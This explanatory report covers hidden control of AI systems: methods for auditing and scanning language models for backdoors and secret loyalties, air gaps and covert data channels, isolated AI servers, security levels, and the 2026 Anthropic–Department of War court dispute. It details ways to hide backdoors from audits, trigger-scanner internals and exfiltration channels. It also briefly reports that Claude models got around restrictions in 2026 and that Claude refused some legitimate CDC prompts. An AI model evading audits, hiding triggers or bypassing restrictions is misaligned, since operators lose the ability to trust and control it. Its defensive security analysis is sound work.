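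The results depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models trained on documents describing the behaviour. Models trained on example conversations were much harder to audit, especially after the stronger of two kinds of training not to confess. A more capable auditor than Haiku 4.5 might do better, but an attacker could also hide a behaviour more carefully than Sheshadri and colleagues did.

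Banerjee and Aarne expect tests that look inside a model to catch backdoors that questioning misses. In *AuditBench*, however, the tools for examining internals did worse overall than the best questioning tools, partly because the auditor often failed to make good use of a tool's results.

Questioning failed almost completely to reveal the narrow loyalties that Lamerton and Roger studied. They tried five techniques, including asking the model directly and writing the start of its answer for it. None worked if the auditor didn't know which politician the model favoured, even if the auditor knew what kind of conversation would bring the loyalty out. With the politician's name, the best result was 17 per cent. An auditor could test every likely beneficiary in every likely situation, but 100 of each would make 10,000 combinations, and Lamerton and Roger used 20 automated conversations to test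 one combination.

### Scanning a model for triggers

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues developed, looks for triggers without knowing what they are or what they do. It relies on the tendency of models to memorise some of their training data, and works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 continuations. Backdoored models often repeat the poisoned examples they learned from, including the trigger.
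2. It picks out fragments of text that keep recurring.
3. It adds each fragment to ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger. For example, the model may process the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, or its answers may become unusually predictable.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious fragments and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger. In one small model, a single piece of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

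Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed sentence, and five of six whose backdoor produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 per cent.

These results are encouraging for simple backdoors. But the last step used a different scoring rule for each of the two kinds of backdoor, so an operator might have to write a new rule to find another kind, such as one that leaks data. An attacker could also train the model to respond only to the exact trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that customers can use only over the internet. Microsoft recommends the scanner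 as one defence among several.

The scanner may also struggle with triggers that aren't fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one was related to the backdoor. This suggests that the scanner's first step would often find nothing useful in such a model, although it wasn't a test of the complete scanner.

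Other methods look for a trigger's effects inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders on models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. However, the features that detected the trigger didn't always control the behaviour, so disabling them might leave the backdoor working. The researchers also knew the triggers in advance, whereas an operator won't normally have prompts that set off the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues raise the same problem with an earlier method that accurately detected when a sleeper agent was misbehaving.

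Banerjee and Aarne conclude that operators may never be certain a model hasn't been compromised, and they recommend also using AI control, which means limiting the harm a compromised model could do. An operator can give the model narrow tasks, monitor what it does and block dangerous actions. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest buying models from several developers and using them to check each other's work, so that an attacker would have to compromise more than one.

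## What does disconnecting an AI system from networks exclude, and what does it leave?

Disconnecting an AI system from networks stops outsiders from logging in to it or sending it live commands. It leaves open every route that depends on people carrying something in or out, and it doesn't remove a backdoor already inside the system. But it can keep an outsider from using an undetected backdoor, which is valuable when operators can't be certain that a model or chip has none.

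### How an air gap differs from other kinds of isolation

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and less trusted networks. One standard definition requires that the systems have no physical connection and that any transfer of data between them is manual and under human control. This definition doesn't mention radio, and Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, quotes a proposal, made to an industry forum on web security, to add "or wirelessly" to the first condition.

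A firewalled network has a route to the outside, and rules control what may use it. The software vendor VIDIZMO points out that an owner can permit a licence check or a model download just by adding a rule. An intruder who controls the firewall can add one too. TechTarget's *air gapping* describes "logical" air gaps, which use encryption and access rules to separate systems on the same network. These can be useful, but the systems remain physically connected.

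A private cloud region is a data centre, or part of one, that a cloud company sets aside for one customer or government. Even if the region has no link to the public internet, the company's staff may still reach it over their own management network, in which case the company remains a controller.

A data diode is a device that lets data travel in only one direction, according to NIST's *Data Diode* entry. A simple one has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other, with nothing that could send light back. Most network programs expect a reply to each message, so the diode needs software on each side to stand in for the program on the other. NIST's *unidirectional gateway* entry describes this combination of hardware and software.

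What a data diode protects depends on its direction. The security vendor OPSWAT describes diodes that send status reports and logs out of a system but block commands from coming in. A diode that points inwards keeps secrets from leaving but lets commands in.

| Arrangement | Is there a network route in? | Can someone outside send a live command? |
|---|---|---|
| Firewalled network | Yes, limited by rules | Yes, if a rule permits it or somebody changes the rules |
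| Private cloud region | Often, for the cloud company's staff | The cloud company may be able to |
| Diode pointing inwards | Yes | Yes, but the sender sees no reply |
| Diode pointing outwards | No | No |
| Air gap | No | No |

### What an air gap excludes

A disconnected machine can't be infected by malware that spreads over the internet or receive commands from an attacker's server, as Trend Micro's *A Look at the Threats to Air-Gapped Systems* explains. Disconnection would also have prevented remote use of several hidden controls found in real products. The Unitree robot could not have opened its tunnel, and nobody on the internet could have retrieved a BMC's password code. InterBase's built-in login would still have worked, but only for people already on the isolated network.

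Someone outside can still control a disconnected system by withholding something it needs. If a program stops when it can't renew its licence, its vendor can shut it down by not renewing the licence. The same is true of a chip with the kind of licensed off-switch that Petrie proposes. Before disconnecting a system, an operator therefore has to find out what it needs from outside and how long it can run without those things.

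Air gaps also fail when someone accidentally connects systems that were meant to stay separate. Many classified US networks run automatic tests to see whether they can reach the internet. One expert told RAND, a US research organisation, that unintended communication occurred about 300 times a year (*Securing AI Model Weights*, 2024). The report doesn't say whether that figure covers one network or many.

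An attacker can also provoke such a mistake. RAND describes a scheme in which the attacker disrupts an important service, expecting that staff hurrying to repair it will connect outside equipment to the isolated system. The attacker can then reach the system through that equipment. Ordinary maintenance creates a similar opening, because a technician's laptop may have been on the internet recently.

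### Stuxnet and code that needs no live direction

Stuxnet is a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. By the time security researchers discovered it in 2010, it had sabotaged equipment at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where the control systems had no internet connection. According to Computer Hope's *Air gap* entry, it got in on a USB drive that somebody plugged into a computer on the plant's network. RAND reports that it used at least four zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

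Once inside, Stuxnet searched for a particular arrangement of industrial controllers. On other computers it spread but sabotaged nothing. Where it found the right arrangement, it changed the speed of the centrifuges, the machines that spin uranium gas, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The code already contained a description of the target and instructions for the attack, so nobody had to send it orders during the attack. Most accounts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially confirmed this.

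An air gap can't rule out a controller who makes all the decisions in advance, but it does make that controller's task harder. Stuxnet's developers needed detailed knowledge of the plant, because a program that can't receive new instructions can handle only the situations its developers have planned for.

Attackers don't always have to plan everything in advance, because removable media can carry messages both ways. RAND cites a study by the security company ESET of 17 families of malware that used USB devices to get into air-gapped networks over 15 years, all of them probably linked to states. Many ran for years before anyone detected them. Almost half started automatically when somebody plugged in the device, and almost half could take commands in and bring results out:

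1. Malware on a connected computer hides a command on a USB stick.
2. An employee carries the stick to the isolated system.
3. Malware there carries out the command and hides the result on the stick.
4. The employee takes the stick back, and the connected computer sends the result to the attacker.

The employee doesn't know about any of this. Each exchange might take days, so the attacker can't react quickly to what happens inside, but someone who only wants to change a setting or steal a password may not be in a hurry.

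### Signals through heat, sound, light and radio

Researchers have repeatedly shown that a computer without a network connection can send data by changing something a nearby device can sense. Most of these covert channels need malware on the sending computer, so they let someone who has already compromised the machine extract information but don't give anyone else access to it.

*SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026), for example, assumes that the attacker's malware already has administrator rights. The malware switches a USB device on and off, and a phone plugged in to charge registers the changes as ones and zeros. In another version, a person or camera watches a USB mouse's light. In a third, a radio receiver picks up the interference, though its antenna had to touch the cable.

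Choi and colleagues also compare the data rates of earlier channels. *SmartAttack* (2025) adds a smartwatch that listens for sounds too high for people to hear, which a ban on phones alone would not exclude. The table gives approximate experimental results, and the last column shows how long each channel would take to send a 256-bit encryption key.

| Signal | Receiver | Range | Bits per second | Time to send a key |
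|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat from a processor | Temperature sensor in the next computer | 40 cm | 1 to 8 per hour | 32 hours to 11 days |
| USB device switching on and off | Charging phone, or a camera | Cable or line of sight | 0.2 to 1 | 4 to 21 minutes |
| Magnetic field from a processor | Phone | 12 cm | Up to 5 | 51 seconds |
| Sound from an internal speaker | Microphone | 1.5 m | Up to 20 | 13 seconds |
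| Very high sound | Smartwatch | 6 m | Up to 50 | 5 seconds |
| Sound between loudspeakers | Speakers or headphones used as microphones | 9 m | 10 to 166 | 2 to 26 seconds |
| Radio from a USB connection | Radio receiver | A few metres | 160 to 640 | Under 2 seconds |
| Changes in mains current | Sensor on the wiring | Along the wiring | 10 or 1,000 | Under 30 seconds |
| Flashing hard-drive light | Light sensor | Line of sight | Up to 4,000 | Under 0.1 seconds |

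These rates are high enough to send a key or a password but far too low for a large AI model. A one-terabyte model file contains eight trillion bits, so sending it would take about 250 years even at 1,000 bits per second. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues on similar grounds that inspectors of an AI data centre can tolerate slow leaks. A few thousand bits per second is too slow for separate sites to train a model together in the usual way.

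That argument is weaker for hidden control, because a command can be much shorter than a key. A single bit could start a dormant program. The heat channel works in both directions, and at eight bits an hour it could deliver that bit in less than ten minutes. The receiving machine would still need malware and a suitable sensor, so operators have a good reason to remove microphones and cameras.

Some leaks don't require malware. RAND cites an experiment in which Daniel Genkin and colleagues recovered decryption keys by measuring a computer's stray electrical signals from outside the room, using equipment that cost about $3,000. Shielded rooms and cabinets protect against this. The shielded cabinets in one proposed standard for AI companies reduce the power of radio signals by a factor of ten billion across a wide range of frequencies, but they don't stop someone from reading a screen through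 a window.

### Running an isolated AI server

Suppose the company from the earlier examples buys a second AI server for confidential work and keeps it off every network. The most detailed public guidance for such a system is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the draft standard that calls for those cabinets. It is for leading AI developers that expect attacks by powerful states, so the company would adopt only parts of it.

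The work starts with the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues call for physical inspection of critical parts, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. They would also test the security functions of a sample of AI chips, for instance by checking that a chip refuses unsigned firmware. The company will probably have to settle for checking seals and serial numbers and comparing the firmware with the vendor's hashes. It should buy and inspect spare parts at the same time, because a replacement ordered during a breakdown is likely to get less scrutiny.

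The company then brings in the weights and software. Shakudo, which sells AI systems for offline use, describes downloading everything on a connected machine, checking it there and carrying it in on approved media. The server can't fetch a missing library later, so the download list has to be complete before the first day. The company should add a staging machine that belongs to neither network, where staff examine the media before anything reaches the server. Thiergart and colleagues would keep all outside data in such a staging area until it passes automatic screening, and have people review whatever the screening flags. They admit that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

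Staff then verify the signatures and hashes on the staging machine and again on the server, in case the staging machine has altered a file. The supplier's hash and public key should arrive by a different route from the files, because someone who can replace a download can often replace the hash printed beside it.

Before the new software goes into service, the company runs it on a separate offline test machine. If a program keeps trying to reach an outside address, testers should find out why, although many legitimate programs do this to look for updates. Testers can also set the clock forward by months to see whether anything changes. This catches only date-based triggers that fall within the period tested.

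From then on, two people approve each change. Thiergart and colleagues go further and require two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is in the most secure rooms. This makes it harder for one person to plug something in unseen, which an approval system on the server could not prevent.

The company also removes the server's radio hardware, or disables it if removal isn't possible, and turns off remote management. Otherwise, if the isolated room has an internal network, anyone on that network might reach the BMC through the socket it shares with the main system. Staff should make these changes before the server first starts in the room and check them after every firmware update, since an update can restore the factory settings.

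Logs go to a separate machine with write-once storage, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones. If a diode carries the logs there, nobody can use the log machine to send commands to the server.

Media leaving the isolated room need as much control as media entering it. A simple rule is that a USB stick that has been in the room never leaves. This prevents the two-way exchange that the malware ESET studied relied on. When results have to leave, a second person can check exactly what will be copied before staff write it to a new disc and record who took the disc and where.

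Finally, the company plans for failures. It keeps tested copies of the system, including old versions of the weights and settings, on media that the server can't alter, and it decides in advance what staff may do in an emergency. At RAND's highest security level, staff may not connect outside devices to an isolated system even to fix a critical fault. A company that can't accept the resulting downtime should keep a clean set of diagnostic tools permanently in the room.

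### What AI adds

An isolated database may need only small updates, but a new version of an AI model can require importing a terabyte or more. Copying and hashing that much data takes half an hour to several hours, which is tolerable. The harder problem is that every new model is another file that the staging machine can't search for a backdoor as it might search a program.

The trigger for a model's backdoor can also reach an isolated model inside legitimate data. For example, the model might summarise reports that analysts bring in from outside, and anyone who can get a sentence into one of those reports can send the model a message. Banerjee and Aarne give a military example, an autonomous weapon with a backdoor that makes it avoid targets displaying a certain visual marker. This trigger could work even if the weapon had no radio, because its camera would pick up the marker. An attacker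 still has to get the backdoor into the model first, but isolating the site where the model runs does not prevent that.

Agents with tools weaken one of the protections that an air gap gave against Stuxnet. Stuxnet's developers had to anticipate what their code would find, but an agent can examine an unfamiliar system, write new code and try again when something fails. A sufficiently capable model with a secret loyalty could pursue its aim inside the disconnected network without instructions from anyone. There is no public example of this, but the Claude models that found their own ways around restrictions in 2026 had some of the necessary skills.

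Thiergart and colleagues therefore count misaligned or compromised models as a kind of insider. Their draft has no measures specifically for misaligned models yet, though many of its defences against states also apply. Under the draft, models may run experiments only in confined environments, away from the machines that hold the most valuable weights. Those machines may run only tested and signed code, and nobody may write and run code on them interactively. The draft also raises the possibility that an advanced model could communicate covertly by varying a machine's electromagnetic emissions.

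An AI system's output may be the hardest thing to control, because the system exists to produce it and people willingly move it to other machines. Suppose the isolated model writes software that the company installs on its connected servers. A compromised model could include a subtle flaw, and an outsider who knows about the flaw could attack those servers without access to the isolated system. Checking the output for secrets would miss the flaw, since the code contains no secrets. The company has to review the code as it would any code from an untrusted supplier.

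People also leave with what they remember. In a later report on the research ideas behind AI models, RAND notes that these ideas can leak through conversations or a visible screen, whereas a company can keep model weights on a few secured servers.

### RAND's security levels and the work on SL5

In its 2024 report, RAND sorted protection for model weights into five levels according to the attackers that each should usually stop.

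| Level | Attackers | Typical isolation of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary commercial network security |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Storage on servers only, with guests on a separate network |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Dedicated machines that staff reach only through restricted software |
| SL4 | Leading state groups in their standard operations | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
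| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, except for models in production use |

RAND designed its security levels to prevent theft and explicitly excluded model integrity from its report. A company could therefore meet SL5 while storing a backdoored model. Many of the measures would still hinder a hidden controller, since an attacker who can't reach the weights can't alter them. Thiergart and colleagues also aim to protect integrity, and they treat training data, like hardware, as part of a supply chain that may carry attacks.

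For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues assume an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They place the most valuable weights in enclaves, which are separate areas of an air-gapped network, each within a single building. Their main protection against theft is a physical limit on the speed of outgoing data. At 100,000 bits per second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about two and a half years, while the enclave could still send about 2,000 words every second. The limit works even if nobody notices the theft. It does little against hidden control, because harmful code or a short message fits easily within it.

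The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought they were ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work. The experts also disagreed about SL5 as a whole. At the extremes, some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought nothing could seriously hinder the most capable states.

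The SL5 draft also uses the term "air gap" loosely. It allows an air-gapped network to join several sites over long-distance lines protected by at least two encryption devices from different suppliers. No outside network connects to it, but the lines run through places that the owner doesn't control. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether anyone can secure such lines well enough. If not, developers who train one model at several sites would have to move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted disks.

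In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that proven technology is now enough to build SL5 data centres for running finished models. The proposed design relies on strict partitions, data diodes and mathematical proofs that key components behave correctly. It covers a narrower task than the 2024 judgement did, which helps reconcile the two. It accepts fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, which would make it unsuitable for most research and many commercial services. It is still only a design, and RAND recommends detailed engineering and prototypes next.

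Government guidance specific to AI data centres is at an early stage. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (July 2026) examines threats and gaps and offers basic recommendations. For physical security, Thiergart and colleagues borrow from the US government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence.

### Slower patches and less outside monitoring

Isolation makes a system less convenient to use and, in some ways, harder to protect. F5's *AI security for air-gapped networks* explains that many security products expect an internet connection for licences, new rules and information about current attacks. Without it, they gradually lose the ability to detect new threats. F5 sells products for isolated networks, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but the problem is real. Nobody outside can watch the system for signs of intrusion either. In the Storm-0558 case, the State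 Department noticed the intruders because it was examining logs from its cloud provider. At an isolated site, the site's own staff would have to do all such work.

An outward diode can restore some monitoring by sending logs to specialists elsewhere. Those logs may contain confidential prompts or answers, so the company would have to decide what to leave out. The specialists also couldn't intervene remotely and would have to telephone someone in the room.

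Slower updates leave flaws unpatched for longer, and on an isolated system this may last months. These flaws are less dangerous when attackers can't reach them over the internet, but malware on a USB stick or a dishonest employee can still exploit them. The delay also gives other people time to find a bad update. Freund exposed the xz backdoor 34 days after its first release, so an operator who waited two months before importing new versions would have avoided it.

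The company could quickly import fixes for the programs that open outside files, since an attacker can reach those most easily, and delay other updates longer. Somebody outside the room has to follow security news for every program on the inventory and tell the staff inside which fixes are urgent.

Whether isolation is worth these drawbacks depends mainly on what the system does. In *Securing Intelligence*, a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) argue for air-gapped AI where cloud models raise concerns about security and control of data. RAND recommends its isolated data centres for national security and emergency response. The company's first server answers customers' support tickets all day, and an air gap would make that job nearly impossible. The company could instead keep that server's weights and administrators' controls on an isolated network. Only tickets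 and answers would cross the boundary, through one small program that the company's staff can examine closely. A trigger hidden in a ticket would still get through, but an outsider would have no direct network route to the administrators' login.

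## Could a vendor control an AI model inside a classified military network?

A vendor can't log in to a model inside a classified network or switch it off unless it has a way into that network. But it can shape how the model behaves before delivery. In 2026 this difference became central to a court dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department first warned that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a military operation. It later dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

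### The contract behind the dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

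In autumn 2025 the department asked for permission to use Claude for anything lawful. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth ordered the department to label the company a supply-chain risk, which bars a supplier from certain government contracts. Hegseth formally applied the label on 3 March under two laws.

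### The memorandum of 2 March

The department made its technical case in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. He said Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during combat if it felt that someone had crossed its red lines. He also warned that the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, which he called "drift", and argued that the contract terms gave Anthropic a veto over operations.

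Michael did not describe any technical means by which Anthropic could do these things. The memorandum also ran together three claims that need different evidence:

| Claim | What happened to it in court | Would an air gap prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic could reach the model while it was running | The department dropped it | Yes, if there really is no connection |
| Anthropic could hide unwanted behaviour in a model before delivering it | A California judge found no basis for suspecting this; an appeals court in Washington called a broader fear about Claude's design reasonable | No |
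| Anthropic openly limited how the department could use the model | Both sides agreed that it did | No |

### Could Anthropic reach the running model?

Anthropic answered the first claim with sworn statements from its chief science officer and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. They said Anthropic supplies the model to the department or its main contractor, and after that can't log in to it, alter it, shut it down or see what anyone asks it.

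They also said that deployed models are static. Their weights don't change as people use them, so they can't drift by themselves. Anthropic also can't send a small correction the way a software company might. It has to train a new model and replace the old one completely, and the department and its cloud providers test the replacement before the department approves it.

Claude Gov contains one monitoring program, which gives each prompt a risk score. The program can't affect the model's behaviour, and Anthropic can't see the scores. In the commercial version of Claude, by contrast, Anthropic's safeguards can sometimes intervene when they detect harmful activity.

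S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that at a hearing in March, the government's lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic lacked access after deployment. The government also conceded that it had no evidence Anthropic could update a model on the department's systems without consent. On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation, but in a second statement on 24 March, Michael discussed only the risk from updates. The department later wrote that real-time access was not its "true concern".

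On 27 August the California judge, Rita Lin, found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor access to deployed models. The finding rested on Anthropic's own statements, which the department did not rebut, and not on an independent inspection. Still, the department's failure to rebut them is fairly strong evidence, because it controlled the systems and had strong reason to look for a connection. It told the court that it was auditing its Anthropic software for malicious intrusions, but never claimed to have found one.

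The finding covers only Anthropic. The cloud providers and contractors that run the platforms may well be able to stop the model or change its settings, which would make them controllers too, but Lin did not need to decide whether they can.

### Could Anthropic build in control beforehand?

A static model can still contain a hidden trigger. If a vendor trained the model to give bad advice whenever it detected a certain kind of operation, it could fail during a mission. To users, this would look much like a remote shut-off, but the vendor couldn't stop the failure once the model was in use.

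The department adopted a similar argument after dropping the claim of live access. Its lawyers wrote that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance to reflect the company's moral and policy judgements, and called the threat "model poisoning". In a brief quoted in Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*, Anthropic called the label "a supply-chain risk designation in search of a justification".

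The second argument is technically stronger than the first, even if the department reached it late. Researchers have already trained models with hidden behaviour that ordinary questioning often fails to reveal. An air gap doesn't prevent this, because the department itself would bring the altered model into the network.

The main protection is testing. The department and its cloud providers give each new model prompts that resemble its intended work, then compare its answers with those of people and with baseline model results. Anthropic responds to feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests. Lin noted that the department offered no evidence that these tests would miss a vulnerability Anthropic had introduced.

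That finding concerns what the department proved. Testing with realistic prompts should expose a model that refuses common tasks or performs them badly, but it can easily miss a rare trigger. The department could have strengthened its case by citing published experiments on this point.

However, those experiments would have applied equally to every other AI company. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If the department replaced Claude with a competitor's model, the competitor would have the same opportunity to hide something in it.

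The department therefore needed a reason to distrust Anthropic in particular. According to Courthouse News, the department's lawyer argued that the company had raised concerns about military actions, wanted to dictate how the department used its technology, and might go further by manipulating that technology. Lin saw no logical reason to infer secret sabotage from open disagreement. She found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic had tried to interfere with operations or planned to.

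Lin also pointed out that the department decides when to install a new model, so the risk from future versions was not an emergency. The department could keep running a version it had already tested. That would protect against a poisoned update but not against anything hidden in the current version, and the department's AI would gradually fall behind.

### Limits that Anthropic stated openly

Anthropic's two restrictions were never hidden, so they don't fit the definition of a backdoor. They could still affect what the department was able to do, through either the contract or the model's training.

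The contract prohibited some uses of Claude Gov, but it could not stop the model from working. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the model and could not directly see how the department used it. If an officer had used the model for something the contract prohibited, Anthropic might never have known.

Michael had also written that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions. In a later statement, Michael traced this claim to a meeting on 4 December 2025, where Anthropic's leaders reportedly said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond its usage policy. A commander who intended to honour such a contract might still have had to wait for the company's answer during an operation, which would make the military dependent on the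 vendor without giving the vendor access to the machine.

Trained refusals are part of the model's weights, so they remain wherever the model is deployed. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Lin found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought the refusals were malicious or even negligent. The incident supports the department's point that a vendor's design choices can obstruct legitimate government work, but it involved the commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and the refusals were obvious to users.

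Another incident damaged trust more. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to one of the department's software suppliers. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says that media reports in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Before the department applied the label, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told it that the company had no objection.

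### Why two courts reached different results

Anthropic had to challenge the two labels separately. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that one of the laws sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. That court was therefore not reviewing Lin's decision.

The law in Lin's case, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as covering covert acts and hacks, not a supplier's public position on contract terms. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond, and she struck down the label.

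Lin thought the government's conduct showed that it did not really fear sabotage. The department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Three days before the label was announced, Hegseth had threatened to use emergency powers to force the company to keep supplying Claude. The day after the formal decision, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. These facts are evidence about the department's motives, but they are little evidence of what Anthropic could technically do.

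The D.C. Circuit applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713. In April it refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court on its reluctance to manage how the department obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September the court ruled for the department by two votes to one.

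The decision depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". The act covers the risk that a person may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" should mean something malicious, like the words before it. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took it to mean "arrange, operate, or control".

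Under that reading, a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating it, even if it does so openly. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to prevent uses that the department considered necessary and authorised by contract. The majority based its decision on the company's actions, whatever its reasons. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

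The majority therefore did not need to find a backdoor or any access to a running model. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm critical of the ruling, says the government had abandoned the claim about deployed models. The court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. On this account, the ruling is consistent with Lin's finding that Anthropic couldn't reach Claude Gov after delivery.

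Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" in context refers to subversive or deceptive interference, not to a company openly enforcing known restrictions on its own product. At the hearing in May, she had called the label "a spectacular overreach".

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions because the two laws use different words. The different wording explains the different readings of supply-chain risk, but it doesn't fully reconcile the rulings. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that the failed contract negotiations had caused the label, not its speech.

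### How much may a military have to trust its vendor?

The department's best argument is that soldiers may die if a model refuses an order during a battle, whether the refusal comes from sabotage, principle or a training error. Nobody can inspect the model fully enough to rule this out beforehand. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas and Rao both raised this problem in May, and that Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". War with Iran began within days of the failed negotiations, so the department had little time to assess how serious the risk was.

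Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds that a company is free to criticise the government and turn down its business. Thayer objects to a vendor supplying something essential to a mission while reserving control over its lawful uses. Katsas concluded that the President and the defense secretary are responsible for weighing an over-restricted model against an under-restricted one.

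Anthropic's best argument is that the department could simply have bought a different model, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The company had stated its limits in the contract, so the department could read them before relying on Claude. One limit also had a safety reason, because Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. A model that picks the wrong target can ruin an operation, just as a refusal can.

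The majority's reading of "manipulate" could also cover almost any supplier. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether it would include a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a customer who doesn't pay. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the court relied on a dictionary even though Congress's words point to different threats.

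The evidence favours Anthropic's position on the running model, but the department is right that nobody can rule out hidden behaviour in the next one. This risk is a reason to test every vendor's models more thoroughly and to avoid depending on a single supplier. It justifies singling out Anthropic only if the company's open objections make secret tampering more likely, and the department produced little evidence that they do. A company planning sabotage would also have had good reason to accept the contract without objecting.

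### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling. Anthropic argued that the ruling turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that presumptively applies to every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

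The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. While the September ruling stands, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling doesn't stop other federal agencies from using Claude.

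## Can operators prove that no second controller exists?

Operators can't prove that a whole working system has no second controller, although they can prove narrower statements about some of its parts. Someone may hold a copy of a server's keys elsewhere, and no inspection of the server can rule that out. Even for software alone, mathematicians have shown that no general method of proof exists.

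### What Rice's theorem and Cohen's result rule out

Rice (1953) showed in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that no general method can take any program that lists numbers and decide whether its list has a given property, if some lists have that property and others don't. The same reasoning applies to anything else that only some programs do, such as accepting a secret password.

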